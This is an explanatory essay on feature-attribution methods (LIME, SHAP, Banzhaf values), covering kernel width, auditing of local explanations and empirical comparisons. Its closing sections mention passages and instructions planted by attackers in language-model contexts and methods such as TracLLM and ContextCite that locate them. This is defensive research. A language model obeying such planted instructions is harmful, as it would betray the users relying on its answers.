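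At first, the critics blamed the whole approach. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that some sets of features should not count at all. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead traces the failures entirely to the value function and keeps the Shapley value. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes a replacement value function, where v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. With this function, each document in the lender's case scores 1/3 and the online channel scores 0.

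*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) states that a feature is irrelevant if and only if its corrected score is zero. Fixing more features can never destroy a guarantee, so no marginal contribution is negative. A relevant feature completes at least one minimal set, where its contribution is positive, while an irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee. This argument depends very little on the Shapley weights. Weighted Banzhaf values with any p strictly between 0 and 1 would give the same result, so the repair gives no reason to prefer one set of sample weights over another.

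The new scores are also less informative because they are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the applicant. Computing them requires knowing which sets of features guarantee the prediction, and querying a large black-box model cannot establish that.

### Whether no axioms would be better

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey claim that every attribution method makes assumptions. They illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Each feature scores 1/2 against a baseline where both are 0, but the second gets all the credit against a baseline where only the second is 0. Similarly, if a lender requires income and employment, the two would share the credit for an approval equally if the applicant is compared with someone who has neither, but employment would get all the credit if the applicant is compared with someone who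 has the income but no job.

LIME also has to replace removed features, so the objection about value functions applies to it as much as to SHAP, and LIME adds an unexplained kernel. Some impossibility results do not depend on the Shapley axioms. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete (ranking every pair of features). Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the lender retrains. This applies equally to LIME's and SHAP's rankings.

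Sarpong and Commey conclude that stating the axioms turns a dispute about which explanation is correct into a modelling decision. That is an improvement, but the decision still needs a reason, and the axioms don't provide one for an applicant whose question they don't fit. The defence shows that having no axioms is no better, but not that the four Shapley axioms are the right ones.

The critics almost always use axioms themselves. Sundararajan and Najmi reject conditional removal because it gives credit to features the model ignores, which violates the dummy axiom as applied to the model. Huang and Marques-Silva want a stricter version that assigns zero to every feature that plays no part in securing the prediction being explained. *Feature Importance* proposes new axioms. The disagreement is mostly about efficiency, additivity, and what "makes no difference" should mean. This disagreement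 does little to support LIME's kernel, because with its default cosine distance the kernel can fail even the weakest version of the dummy axiom, the one that applies only to v.

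## Can any foundation settle how local an explanation should be?

Someone who accepts weighted Banzhaf values still has to choose p, the probability of keeping each feature. The bound on relevance error doesn't determine σ, which sets how local the explanation is, because the bound holds for every σ. Koriche and colleagues call σ "a user-supplied parameter". The Shapley value avoids the choice of p by averaging over every p from 0 to 1.

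But the Shapley axioms take the value function as given, and the value function already includes a choice of how local the explanation is. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than €30,000. Income gets the same Shapley value for an applicant on €31,000 as for one on €200,000, because SHAP draws the replacement values for both from the whole population. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (*On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, 2021) instead draw them mostly from people who resemble the applicant. Nearly everyone who resembles the applicant on €200,000 gets approved, so income scores close to zero for that applicant.

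All the Shapley axioms still hold for this version, called Neighbourhood SHAP. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output in the neighbourhood. But the user again has to choose a kernel width, which sets how closely people must resemble the applicant. Ordinary SHAP is the special case with an infinitely wide neighbourhood, so the axioms don't justify its global comparison any more than a local one.

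| Method | Number left to the user | Most local limit | Least local limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with coin-flip sampling and no penalty | kernel width σ | leave-one-out scores | Banzhaf values |
| Weighted Banzhaf values | p | leave-one-out scores | effect of adding each feature to nothing |
| Anchored linear explanations | concentration σ | only the input itself | all inputs equally likely |
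| Neighbourhood SHAP | width of the neighbourhood | all scores zero | ordinary SHAP |

### Why narrow kernels fail

Accuracy alone cannot settle how local an explanation should be, because a surrogate that only has to match the model at one point can always do so. The factor in the relevance bound, (1 + e^(−σ))^k, approaches its ideal value of 1 as σ grows. But at σ = 10 with 20 features, fewer than one sample in a thousand differs from the input, so the guarantee covers almost nothing except the input itself. Any rule for choosing the width therefore needs another criterion to stop σ from growing this large.

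LIME breaks down sooner because it draws the same widely scattered samples at every kernel width and discounts the distant ones afterwards. With a very narrow kernel, almost all the weight falls on the input itself, which a constant can fit perfectly with every coefficient at zero. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) used tabular LIME without bins to explain a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.75, which the paper treats as the default, LIME gave a normal-looking explanation. At 0.1 every coefficient was zero, and at 100 the order of the features changed.

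When the weights are very small, LIME's default ridge penalty pushes the coefficients toward zero. The penalty stays the same size as the weights shrink, so it eventually outweighs the error from fitting the samples poorly. Without a penalty, least squares depends only on the ratios between the weights, so even tiny weights can determine the coefficients. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) demonstrates the penalty's effect on a curve with one feature, where it badly distorts the fitted line at narrow widths. The paper argues that LIME doesn't need the penalty, because the penalty is useful for noisy data and a model's outputs contain no noise.

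Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width for tabular LIME, partly to avoid these vanishing coefficients. They also note that when the default width is large, every sample in effect gets a weight of 1. Their advice makes the explanations more reliable by giving up locality.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attribute LIME's instability on images to small sample weights. With straight-line distance and σ = 0.25, removing one superpixel cuts a sample's weight to e^(−16), about one ten-millionth. Removing 10 out of 20 cuts it to about 10^(−70). Tan et al. explained predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs, ten times each with different random seeds, and compared the 20 highest-scoring superpixels from each run. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between runs (shared superpixels divided by all those in either list) was only about 0.4. The surrogate also explained almost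 none of the variation in the model's output.

These weights don't match LIME's default image software, which pairs the width of 0.25 with cosine distance. With that pairing, a sample that keeps half its superpixels has a weight of about 0.5. The weights that Tan and colleagues quote when discussing their experiments fit straight-line distance, so the experiments probably used a width meant for cosine distance with straight-line distance. Their results show how badly a mismatched width can hurt LIME, but they are weaker evidence about the default software.

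Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME, moves the weighting into the sampler. One version uses the sampler for weighted Banzhaf values, and they report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples. At σ = 0.25, this sampler keeps each superpixel with a probability of about 0.9999999. For an image with 100 superpixels, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that any of 400 samples would have a superpixel missing. If the experiment used exactly this sampler, nearly every regression was fitted only to copies of the intact photograph, which provide no basis for ranking one superpixel above another. Explanations from such regressions can be perfectly stable without providing any information about the model.

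Another version avoids this problem by adding random noise to the photograph itself. Later results on tabular data are less encouraging. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, tested GLIME and LIME on 18 neural networks. Both methods had an average R² of 0.502, where R² is the share of variation in the output that the surrogate explains. GLIME's explanations were slightly more stable when the input changed a little, with an average overlap of 0.903, compared with 0.878 for LIME.

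Gaudel and colleagues' S-LIME also samples locally, but it weakens features instead of removing them. It draws each superpixel's strength from between 1 − σ and 1, so a small σ dims patches only slightly. As σ shrinks, the scores approach the model's gradient instead of zero. For a neural network that classifies sensor readings from car engines, S-LIME's average R² was 0.73 and LIME's was 0.10. For a logistic regression on reoffending data, S-LIME found all the features that the model used, whereas LIME found 52 per cent.

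S-LIME gained little on decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. It also can't handle text, because a word can't be partially removed. The user still has to choose σ. For three inputs to the same neural network, the best values were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, too far apart for any default to suit all three.

### Samples around the boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues had already argued in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018) that adjusting the width is not enough. If an applicant's income is far below a threshold, the model refuses every similar application, so a surrogate fitted there cannot show what separates refusals from approvals. Their method searches outwards from the input until it finds a point that the model classifies differently. It then draws samples from a small sphere around that point and fits a linear surrogate to them.

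They tested this on random forests for four real datasets. Fidelity measures how well the surrogate separates the model's two classes inside a small sphere around the original input. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Samples around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
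| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning LIME's width hardly helped. The comparison doesn't prove that the boundary is the best centre, though, because Laugel and colleagues also replaced LIME's scattered samples with tightly grouped ones. Tightly grouped samples around the input might have removed much of the difference. The user also has to choose the radius of the sphere, which was 0.3 in these tests.

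ABLE, short for Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation, follows the boundary more closely. It makes 150 slightly altered copies of the input and searches for a small change to each copy that flips the model's decision. It then searches for a small change to the flipped copy that flips the decision back. Each search produces a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all the pairs.

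Khadka and colleagues report an average R² of 0.906 for the best of ABLE's four versions. At least one version beat every rival on 16 of the 18 networks. Three of the versions use the model's gradients. The fourth needs only the model's outputs, as LIME does, and averaged 0.831. But they scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points lay within 0.2 of the input, on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and most networks are close to linear over such a short distance. Laugel and colleagues used the same test region for every method, which is a fairer comparison.

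ABLE uses the radius that gave the highest R² of the five tested. The choice made little difference. With 150 copies, R² fell only from 0.908 to 0.890 as the radius rose from 0.2 to 1. That is reassuring for ABLE's users, but the search covered only small regions and selected for accuracy, which tends to favour the smallest ones.

The best centre for the samples depends on what the applicant wants to know, so tuning can't make one set of samples right for every question. A refused applicant who wants to know what would have changed the outcome should care about the nearest boundary, even if it is far away. If an applicant has been quoted an interest rate and wants to know how it responds to small changes, they should care about the area around their own application.

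### Can statistics choose the width?

Statisticians have long faced a similar problem in local regression, which estimates a curve by fitting nearby data points. A wide window blurs the curve, while a narrow one contains too few points to average out the noise, so the best width is in between. *BayLIME* (2020) describes LIME's width as the same kind of trade-off but finds no effective way to set it. Users can try several widths until the explanation makes sense, but this encourages them to keep the one that confirms what they already believe.

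OptiLIME handles the trade-off between fit and stability by searching for the widest kernel that achieves a minimum R² set by the user. Visani and colleagues expect R² to fall as the kernel widens, because a smooth curve looks less like a straight line over a longer stretch. They also expect the coefficients to become more stable, because regression slopes vary less when the data are more spread out. Both patterns appeared when they tested LIME on a curve with one feature.

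Visani and colleagues then applied OptiLIME to a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 people, with a minimum R² of 0.9. In two explanations with different kernel widths, an extra year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 points to that of a 49-year-old. Adapting the width to each person seems sensible, but Visani and colleagues don't derive the 0.9 minimum, which they call a reasonable level.

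A simple model shows how much depends on that number. Suppose the output is the square of a single feature, the input's value is a, and the samples follow a bell curve around a with standard deviation s. The best straight line then has

R² = 2a² / (2a² + s²)

A minimum R² of 0.9 allows s to be at most 0.47a, while a minimum of 0.8 allows up to 0.71a. The model determines how the permitted width varies between inputs, and the user sets its overall scale by choosing the minimum. At a = 0, the curve's lowest point, R² is zero at every width, so no width satisfies the rule.

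The stability half of the argument is weaker than it looks. Narrowing the neighbourhood makes slopes less stable if the scatter around the line stays the same, as it does with noisy data. But a black-box model has no noise, so the only scatter comes from the surrogate's misfit. If the samples come from the neighbourhood itself and the model is smooth there, halving the width halves their spread but cuts the misfit to about a quarter, so the slope becomes more stable as well as more accurate.

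The trade-off between locality and stability arises largely because LIME draws samples everywhere and then gives most of them little weight. With local sampling and a smooth model, stability across repeated runs gives no reason to stop narrowing the neighbourhood at any particular width. Bandwidth rules from local regression have the same weakness when applied to a model's outputs, because they balance smoothing bias against noise, and the outputs have no noise.

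Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest a rule that doesn't rely on noise. It sets the width so that the nearest 25 per cent of data points carry at most 75 per cent of the weight. This prevents a few neighbours from dominating, but the two percentages are as arbitrary as a σ of 0.25. Their better suggestion is to plot the scores over a range of widths, which needs no extra model queries because only the weights change. An applicant could then see whether income matters at every scale or only in comparison with very different people.

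### Letting the model draw the region

Another approach starts with a finished explanation and measures how far from the input it remains accurate. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest cube around the input in which an explanation's fidelity never falls below a threshold θ. Their algorithm queries the model inside a cube, doubles the cube's size if it finds no violation, and shrinks it if it finds one. This supplies the missing reason to stop, since the aim is to find the largest region where the explanation stays accurate.

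The certificate is probabilistic. If an explanation fails in a fraction q of the cube, Q random queries in the cube will miss every failure with a probability of about e^(−Q·q). When q is 1 per cent, 500 queries will miss every failure less than 1 per cent of the time. When q is one millionth, even 10,000 queries will miss every failure 99 per cent of the time. The search can improve on this by concentrating its queries near the worst points found so far.

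The user still sets θ, and the cube depends on the units. Because its sides are equal, a difference of one year in age counts as much as a difference of one euro in income unless the user rescales them. A large cube also does not prove that an explanation is useful, because an explanation that gives every feature a score of zero will have a very large cube where the model's output is flat.

Amoukou and Brunel try to learn the regions from the model's behaviour. Their main example has the same structure as the lender with separate formulas for younger and older applicants. It has six independent features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The output is x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ is positive. When x₆ is negative, the formula uses x₁ but not x₃. The Shapley value of x₁ is then 3x₁/4, but x₃ still gets x₃/4. If x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.8, the unused x₃ scores 0.2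 and x₁ only 0.15.

LIME does even worse because, with its default bins and width, about 48 per cent of its weighted samples have a positive x₆ and therefore use the wrong formula. As a result, its explanation barely distinguishes the two pairs of features. Stronger locality would largely fix this. For example, with p = 0.9 and replacement values drawn from the data, the weighted Banzhaf values for x₁ and x₃ are 0.95x₁ and 0.05x₃.

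Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse a prediction becomes when the predictor lacks a given feature. It does this for every data point, groups points with similar results, and reports the average for each group. Two applicants can therefore count as "near" each other because the model applies the same rule to both, even if their incomes are far apart. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a group lies entirely within a region where one linear formula applies, its scores depend only on that formula.

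In their experiment, they checked whether the two highest-scoring features were the active ones. R-LOCO was right 97 per cent of the time, LIME 53 per cent and Shapley values 41 per cent. We would expect LIME's result from the way it samples. The Shapley result is puzzling, because exact Shapley values for this model would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from the estimation or scoring, so the experiment makes Shapley values look worse here than they are.

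R-LOCO's regions also depend on choices. If the output is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative, removing either feature increases the error by the same amount on both sides, so R-LOCO can't distinguish the two rules. Amoukou and Brunel show that adding the direction of each error solves this. On a harder model with interactions, R-LOCO's accuracy fell to 67 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for both LIME and Shapley values. Many models also have no convenient regions. A smooth model changes gradually, while a large neural network can have a huge number of linear pieces, each too small to be much use to an applicant.

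Locality is therefore partly a fact about the model and partly a choice. Once we specify a surrogate, a region and a tolerable error, the model determines whether the surrogate is accurate enough, and someone with access to the model can test this. But the purpose of the explanation, not the model, has to determine how much error to tolerate and whether €1,000 of income is a bigger step than a year of employment. If an applicant might earn €1,000 more next year, the relevant region is the same application with up to €1,000 of extra income. This region is a better basis for choosing samples than any default σ, and it can't be derived from the axioms.

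### Why an explanation should state its region

Others can check a local explanation only if whoever chose the region discloses it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around the input, paired with a simple classifier that is supposed to imitate the model there. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the classifier and the model disagree. The region's mass is the share of the whole population inside it.

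LIME normally reports only the local classifier's coefficients. Its kernel implies a rough neighbourhood, but one made of artificial samples and with no boundary. If an auditor finds similar applicants whose decisions contradict the explanation, a lender can easily reply that those applicants were not similar enough. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that Shapley values don't fit their definition at all, because it isn't clear which region or local classifier the values describe. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that users of local surrogates describe the region where the explanation is valid and report how well the surrogate fits there.

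Even when an explanation states its region, it can be hard to audit if the region is tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who sees the model's decision and an explanation for each person in a random sample, but cannot query the model. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some limit. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of people required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the probability mass of the smallest region. They also give an auditing procedure whose required sample size grows at the same rate.

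If each region contains one person in 100,000 and the auditor has data on 10,000 applicants, most regions will contain only the applicant whose decision the lender is explaining. Any explanation that matches that one decision is consistent with the data, including one the lender made up.

Linear explanations may need such small regions to be accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population on three nested spheres, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. For a point on the outer sphere, every linear explanation over a ball either is wrong for at least a sixth of the points in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the population. The example is artificial, but boundaries that curve in many directions are common in image models, and Bhattacharjee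 and von Luxburg expect real explanations of images to be extremely local too.

They conclude that groups of users who see only decisions and explanations can never verify the explanations in such cases, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Query access would remove much of the difficulty, because the auditor could create test cases inside the region instead of waiting for real people to fall into it. If a lender states that its explanation holds for incomes within €5,000 of the applicant's, with everything else unchanged, an auditor can run the model on a few hundred such incomes and count how often the explanation is wrong.

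## Do axiomatic methods explain better when tested?

An auditor has to decide what would make an explanation wrong before counting how often it is wrong. This is easy when a lender states a range of incomes and predicts the decisions within it. It is much harder when LIME and SHAP give different scores for the same loan refusal, because the two methods measure different things.

Researchers have compared axiomatic and heuristic methods in four main ways: asking people to judge the explanations, repeating an explanation to see if it changes, checking the scores against known contributions, and removing high-scoring features to see how the output changes. Each test assumes something about what a good score is, and that assumption can favour one method.

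### Asking people to divide the credit

Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group of 30 read about a sickness score, which is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. This group divided the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Another group of 52 read about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, because the payment depended only on the best result. This group divided the credit for the $5 among the men.

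Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each group with the scores from SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through a neural network. They report that people's answers agreed much more with SHAP than with the other two, but they give no statistic. The table shows the scores that several weightings give for the two stories. Its LIME row uses the kernel from the loan example, so it may not match the LIME scores in the study.

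| Weighting | Each symptom | First man | Second man | Third man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| LIME, σ = 0.25 | −3 | 1.43 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Leave-one-out | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A score of −3 for a fever correctly describes its effect on the sickness score, which would rise from 2 to 5 without the fever, but it looks absurd as a share of that score. People asked to divide a total will naturally produce numbers that add up to it, so the task presupposes efficiency. Asking people what would happen without the fever would probably have favoured LIME.

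The stories also can't show that the Shapley kernel is better than equal weights, because only two features matter in each story, and with two features the Shapley and Banzhaf values are always the same. The study is therefore evidence against using very local weights to divide credit, but not evidence for SHAP in particular.

The SHAP study also did not test whether SHAP's explanations are useful, because the participants wrote explanations and never had to use one. The students who judged the husky classifier used LIME's explanations but had no SHAP explanations to compare them with. A direct comparison would show two groups of loan officers the same refusals, one group with LIME scores and the other with Shapley values, and count how many mistaken refusals each group caught.

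### Getting the same explanation twice

In *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, Honegger (2018) scored LIME and SHAP against three new axioms. Identity requires identical inputs to get identical explanations. Separability requires different inputs to get different explanations, and stability requires similar inputs to get similar ones. Honegger expected SHAP to score higher because it satisfies the Shapley axioms.

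On 5,355 house-price predictions from an ensemble of decision trees, SHAP satisfied identity every time and LIME never did, because LIME draws new random samples on each run. To measure stability, Honegger ranked the other houses by their similarity to a given house, then by the similarity of their explanations, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation averaged 0.70 for SHAP and 0.49 for LIME. Both methods satisfied separability for more than 99.99 per cent of pairs.

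The results were similar on a second dataset, about machine failures. With a tree ensemble, 99.9 per cent of SHAP's explanations satisfied separability, compared with 89 per cent of LIME's. With a neural network, both methods reached 100 per cent.

These axioms can't support Honegger's conclusion that SHAP's explanations are more accurate and easier to interpret. A method that ignored the model and returned each house's own features as its scores would satisfy identity and separability perfectly, and its stability correlation would be close to 1, well above SHAP's. Separability can even penalise a correct explanation because, as Honegger acknowledges, two houses that differ only in a feature the model ignores should get the same scores.

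The Shapley axioms also do little to explain SHAP's perfect record on identity. For tree ensembles, Honegger used Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm designed for such models. KernelSHAP, by contrast, usually has to sample, and its scores can then change between runs, as Patel (2026) found in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people in a census dataset with 12 features. When only the random seed changed, age's share of all the scores moved about five times as much in LIME as in KernelSHAP.

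But KernelSHAP evaluated the model 12 times as often as LIME. LIME used 5,000 perturbed samples, while KernelSHAP used 1,500 subsets and averaged each over 40 background rows, for 60,000 evaluations. If LIME's random error falls with the square root of the number of samples, as sampling error usually does, giving it 60,000 samples would reduce the gap from a factor of 5.1 to about 1.5.

Patel also rounded each person's age to the middle of a wide bin before passing it to the unchanged model. LIME was more stable in this test. With three equal-width bins, the age score moved by 5.2 per cent of the total in KernelSHAP and 1.2 per cent in LIME. LIME's score moved less for all six ways of binning. So in this experiment, SHAP looks more stable when we repeat the explanation, but LIME looks more stable when we change how age is recorded.

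KernelSHAP's larger change is not an error, because the model received a different age and efficiency requires the scores to follow the output. Patel proves that explaining the model with rounding built in gives the same KernelSHAP scores as rounding the person's age and the background data first. Patel also notes that LIME's intercept can absorb such a shift. Whether an explanation should change here depends on what we want it to describe, and we can't decide that from stability alone. GLIME's stable explanations from nearly intact photographs were an extreme case of the same problem.

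Stability and computing time still matter to someone who has to rely on a score. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in a fairness test on synthetic data, and describes LIME as slower than versions of SHAP built for particular model types. With the neural network, however, Honegger had to use KernelSHAP, which took more than five minutes per explanation, while LIME took seconds. Explaining 5,456 predictions took over two weeks on three virtual machines.

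### When the true contributions are known

A test against known contributions seems much less open to dispute. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues used a model that ranks search results by adding up 100 sub-scores. A separate small neural network computes each sub-score from a single feature, so the features can't interact. The researchers treated each sub-score as its feature's true contribution and tested how well different methods recovered the order of the features by contribution.

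They explained the documents ranked second and tenth for 20 queries, with 500 to 5,000 samples. The table shows the overlap between the estimated and true top features at 5,000 samples, where higher is better. The first two rows are their own versions of LIME, which draw samples differently and skip feature selection.

| Method | Document ranked 2nd | Document ranked 10th |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with Latin hypercube sampling | 2.46 | 2.31 |
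| LIME with Gaussian sampling | 2.44 | 2.31 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Standard LIME | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Random scores | 1.93 | 1.93 |

KernelSHAP and standard LIME performed barely better than random scores. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the list, no method was far above random. The result is surprising because exact Shapley values would recover each feature's contribution to an additive model relative to the baseline.

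KernelSHAP may score low largely because Shapley values measure contributions relative to the baseline, while this test uses the raw sub-scores. Suppose one of the small networks returns 2 for every document. Its feature never affects the ranking, so its Shapley value is zero, but this test counts its true contribution as 2. We could also add 1 to one sub-score and subtract 1 from another for every document. This would change the "true" contributions without changing the model's behavior, so no method that only queries the model could detect it. KernelSHAP's low score is therefore weak evidence that it explained the model badly.

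Better-designed additive tests could subtract each sub-score's average first. They would be a good way to catch poor sampling, unsuitable penalties and programming mistakes, but they couldn't show which foundation is right. Without a penalty, the kernels differ only in how they divide interactions, and the correct division depends on which foundation one accepts.

### Removing sentences from a prompt

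Removal tests don't require knowing each feature's true contribution. If a feature mattered, removing it should change the output. Lundberg and Lee used this idea on a network that recognises handwritten digits. For 20 images of an 8, they masked the 20 per cent of pixels that each method chose as the best way to turn the 8 into a 3. Methods closer to Shapley values did better, as measured by the change in the network's output. LIME and SHAP were both run with 50,000 samples, many more than most users would run.

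Recent removal tests mostly concern language models. A model that answers a question from documents in its prompt may use only a few sentences of them, and context attribution tries to identify which sentences led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats each sentence as a feature. It keeps or removes each one by a coin flip and records the probability p that the model still gives the original answer. It then uses Lasso to fit a linear model to the logit of p, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens, the words or word fragments a language model processes.

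Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly LIME with a uniform kernel. Without Lasso, it would estimate the Banzhaf values of the logit. They tested it on two language models and three datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each, and used two measures:

- How far does the answer's log-probability fall when we remove the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences?
- Do the scores correctly rank the effects of removing random sets of sentences?

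Each measure favours a particular method. On the first, no method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is removed, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. The second favours equal weights, because it uses the same kind of random removals that ContextCite fits its surrogate to. Even so, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and several other baselines with only 32 altered prompts, whereas leave-one-out needs one for every sentence.

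Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the first measure to compare ContextCite with KernelSHAP, which has the better-known axioms. ContextCite found more influential sentences, especially when there were few altered prompts. The first measure is a fairer test for this comparison than the second would have been.

One likely reason is that Shapley values are harder to estimate from a few samples. Samples drawn in proportion to the Shapley kernel tend to keep either very few sentences or nearly all of them, so sentences often appear and disappear together. With 98 sentences, as in one of the paper's examples, the correlation between the presence of any two sentences is about 0.61. Deciding whether to keep each sentence by a separate coin flip reduces this correlation to zero, which makes it much easier for a regression to separate the sentences' effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem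 showing that the number of altered prompts needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

KernelSHAP's disadvantage would shrink with more samples, but every sample requires another run of a language model. With 32 runs, a good estimate of a simpler quantity may be more useful than a guarantee about exact Shapley values.

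### Five copies of the same answer

Wang, Zou and colleagues reached a different ranking in *TracLLM* (2025), which tries to find the passages in a long context that are responsible for an answer, including passages planted by an attacker. Among existing methods, those based on Shapley values performed best but needed a great deal of computation as the context grew. ContextCite performed less well.

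Repeated information may explain part of the difference. Suppose five planted passages each contain the same false answer, and any one of them is enough to make the model give it. Removing one passage has no effect, so every leave-one-out score is zero. Equal weights give each passage a score of 1/16, because a passage matters only when coin flips have removed the other four, while the Shapley value is 1/5. These scores are based on the probability of the answer, and ContextCite's logits would give different numbers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues themselves expect ContextCite's linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information.

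Wang and colleagues then changed the Shapley value to average only each passage's largest marginal contributions, for example the top 20 per cent. A planted passage comes first among the five copies in a fifth of all random orders, so its score rises from 1/5 to 1. The five scores now add up to 5 for an output of 1, which violates the efficiency axiom. Taking the largest values also violates linearity, but neither violation matters much to someone looking for planted passages.

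Averaging only the top fifth of a passage's measured contributions makes relevant passages easier to find, but it can also make irrelevant ones look relevant. If an irrelevant passage's measured contributions follow a bell curve centered on zero, the average of its top fifth is about 1.4 standard deviations above zero.

TracLLM first scores groups of passages to reduce the number of model runs. If the user wants the five most important of 200 passages, TracLLM divides them into ten groups, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits those and repeats until each group contains one passage. It found 89 per cent of the malicious passages planted by one attack on a question-answering dataset. Since TracLLM used both this search and the altered scores, the result doesn't show how much either contributed.

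Newer methods have also moved away from the choice between LIME and Shapley. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits no surrogate and identifies important sentences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines how little computation is needed to estimate the output after removing each token, for all tokens at once.

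They replace each token's on-off switch with a dial, so that the model can partly suppress a token. They then expand the output as a Taylor series in the dial settings. The effect of turning one dial all the way is a first-order term, proportional to the turn, plus higher-order terms that correct for curvature. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, gives the first-order terms for all tokens in one pass, and random combinations of dials help to estimate the higher-order ones. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of model evaluations needed for an error of about ε is at most proportional to

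√(log(1/ε)) / ε

This doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The evaluations are more demanding than ordinary model runs because they require derivatives.

This is a strong result about estimation, and stating the target first made it possible. But it doesn't show that leave-one-out is the right target. With five copies of a false answer, even a perfect estimate would show that removing any one makes no difference.

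### A winner for each criterion

*MaxShapley* (2025), which assigns credit to the sources behind an AI search engine's answer, evaluates methods by two criteria. The first compares each method's ranking of sources with the ranking by full Shapley values, so a leave-one-out method is wrong by this standard whenever it disagrees with Shapley, even if it perfectly predicts the effect of removing a source. The second compares each method's top sources with those that human annotators selected.

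Human annotations may not show which sources caused a model's answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that caused an answer from sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a false answer, that sentence caused the answer but doesn't support it. An annotator looking for support would leave the sentence out, so a method that correctly identified it as a cause would score lower.

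Users face the same difficulty and have no benchmark to settle it. Patel reports that Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that practitioners resolve the disagreement with ad hoc heuristics. More benchmarks won't necessarily help, because users would still need to know which error matters. In Koriche and colleagues' experiments, LIME usually did better on fidelity error and worse on relevance error.

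Tests can settle narrower questions. If we choose Shapley values as the target, we can measure which algorithm gets closest for a given number of model runs. Lundberg and Lee did this with two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other only 3 of 100. They found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than an older sampling method. They also found that LIME's scores could differ a lot from Shapley values, though this is an error only if the goal is to compute Shapley values.

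Practical tasks can test axiomatic and heuristic methods against a criterion that comes from neither approach, without an agreed definition of importance. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in a prompt, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers also found that a language model checked its own answers more accurately when it saw only ContextCite's top sources instead of the whole context. Adding KernelSHAP to both tests, with the same number of model runs, would show whether its axioms help with these tasks. The answer could easily be different for a refused applicant who wants the weights of the reasons to sum to the model's score.
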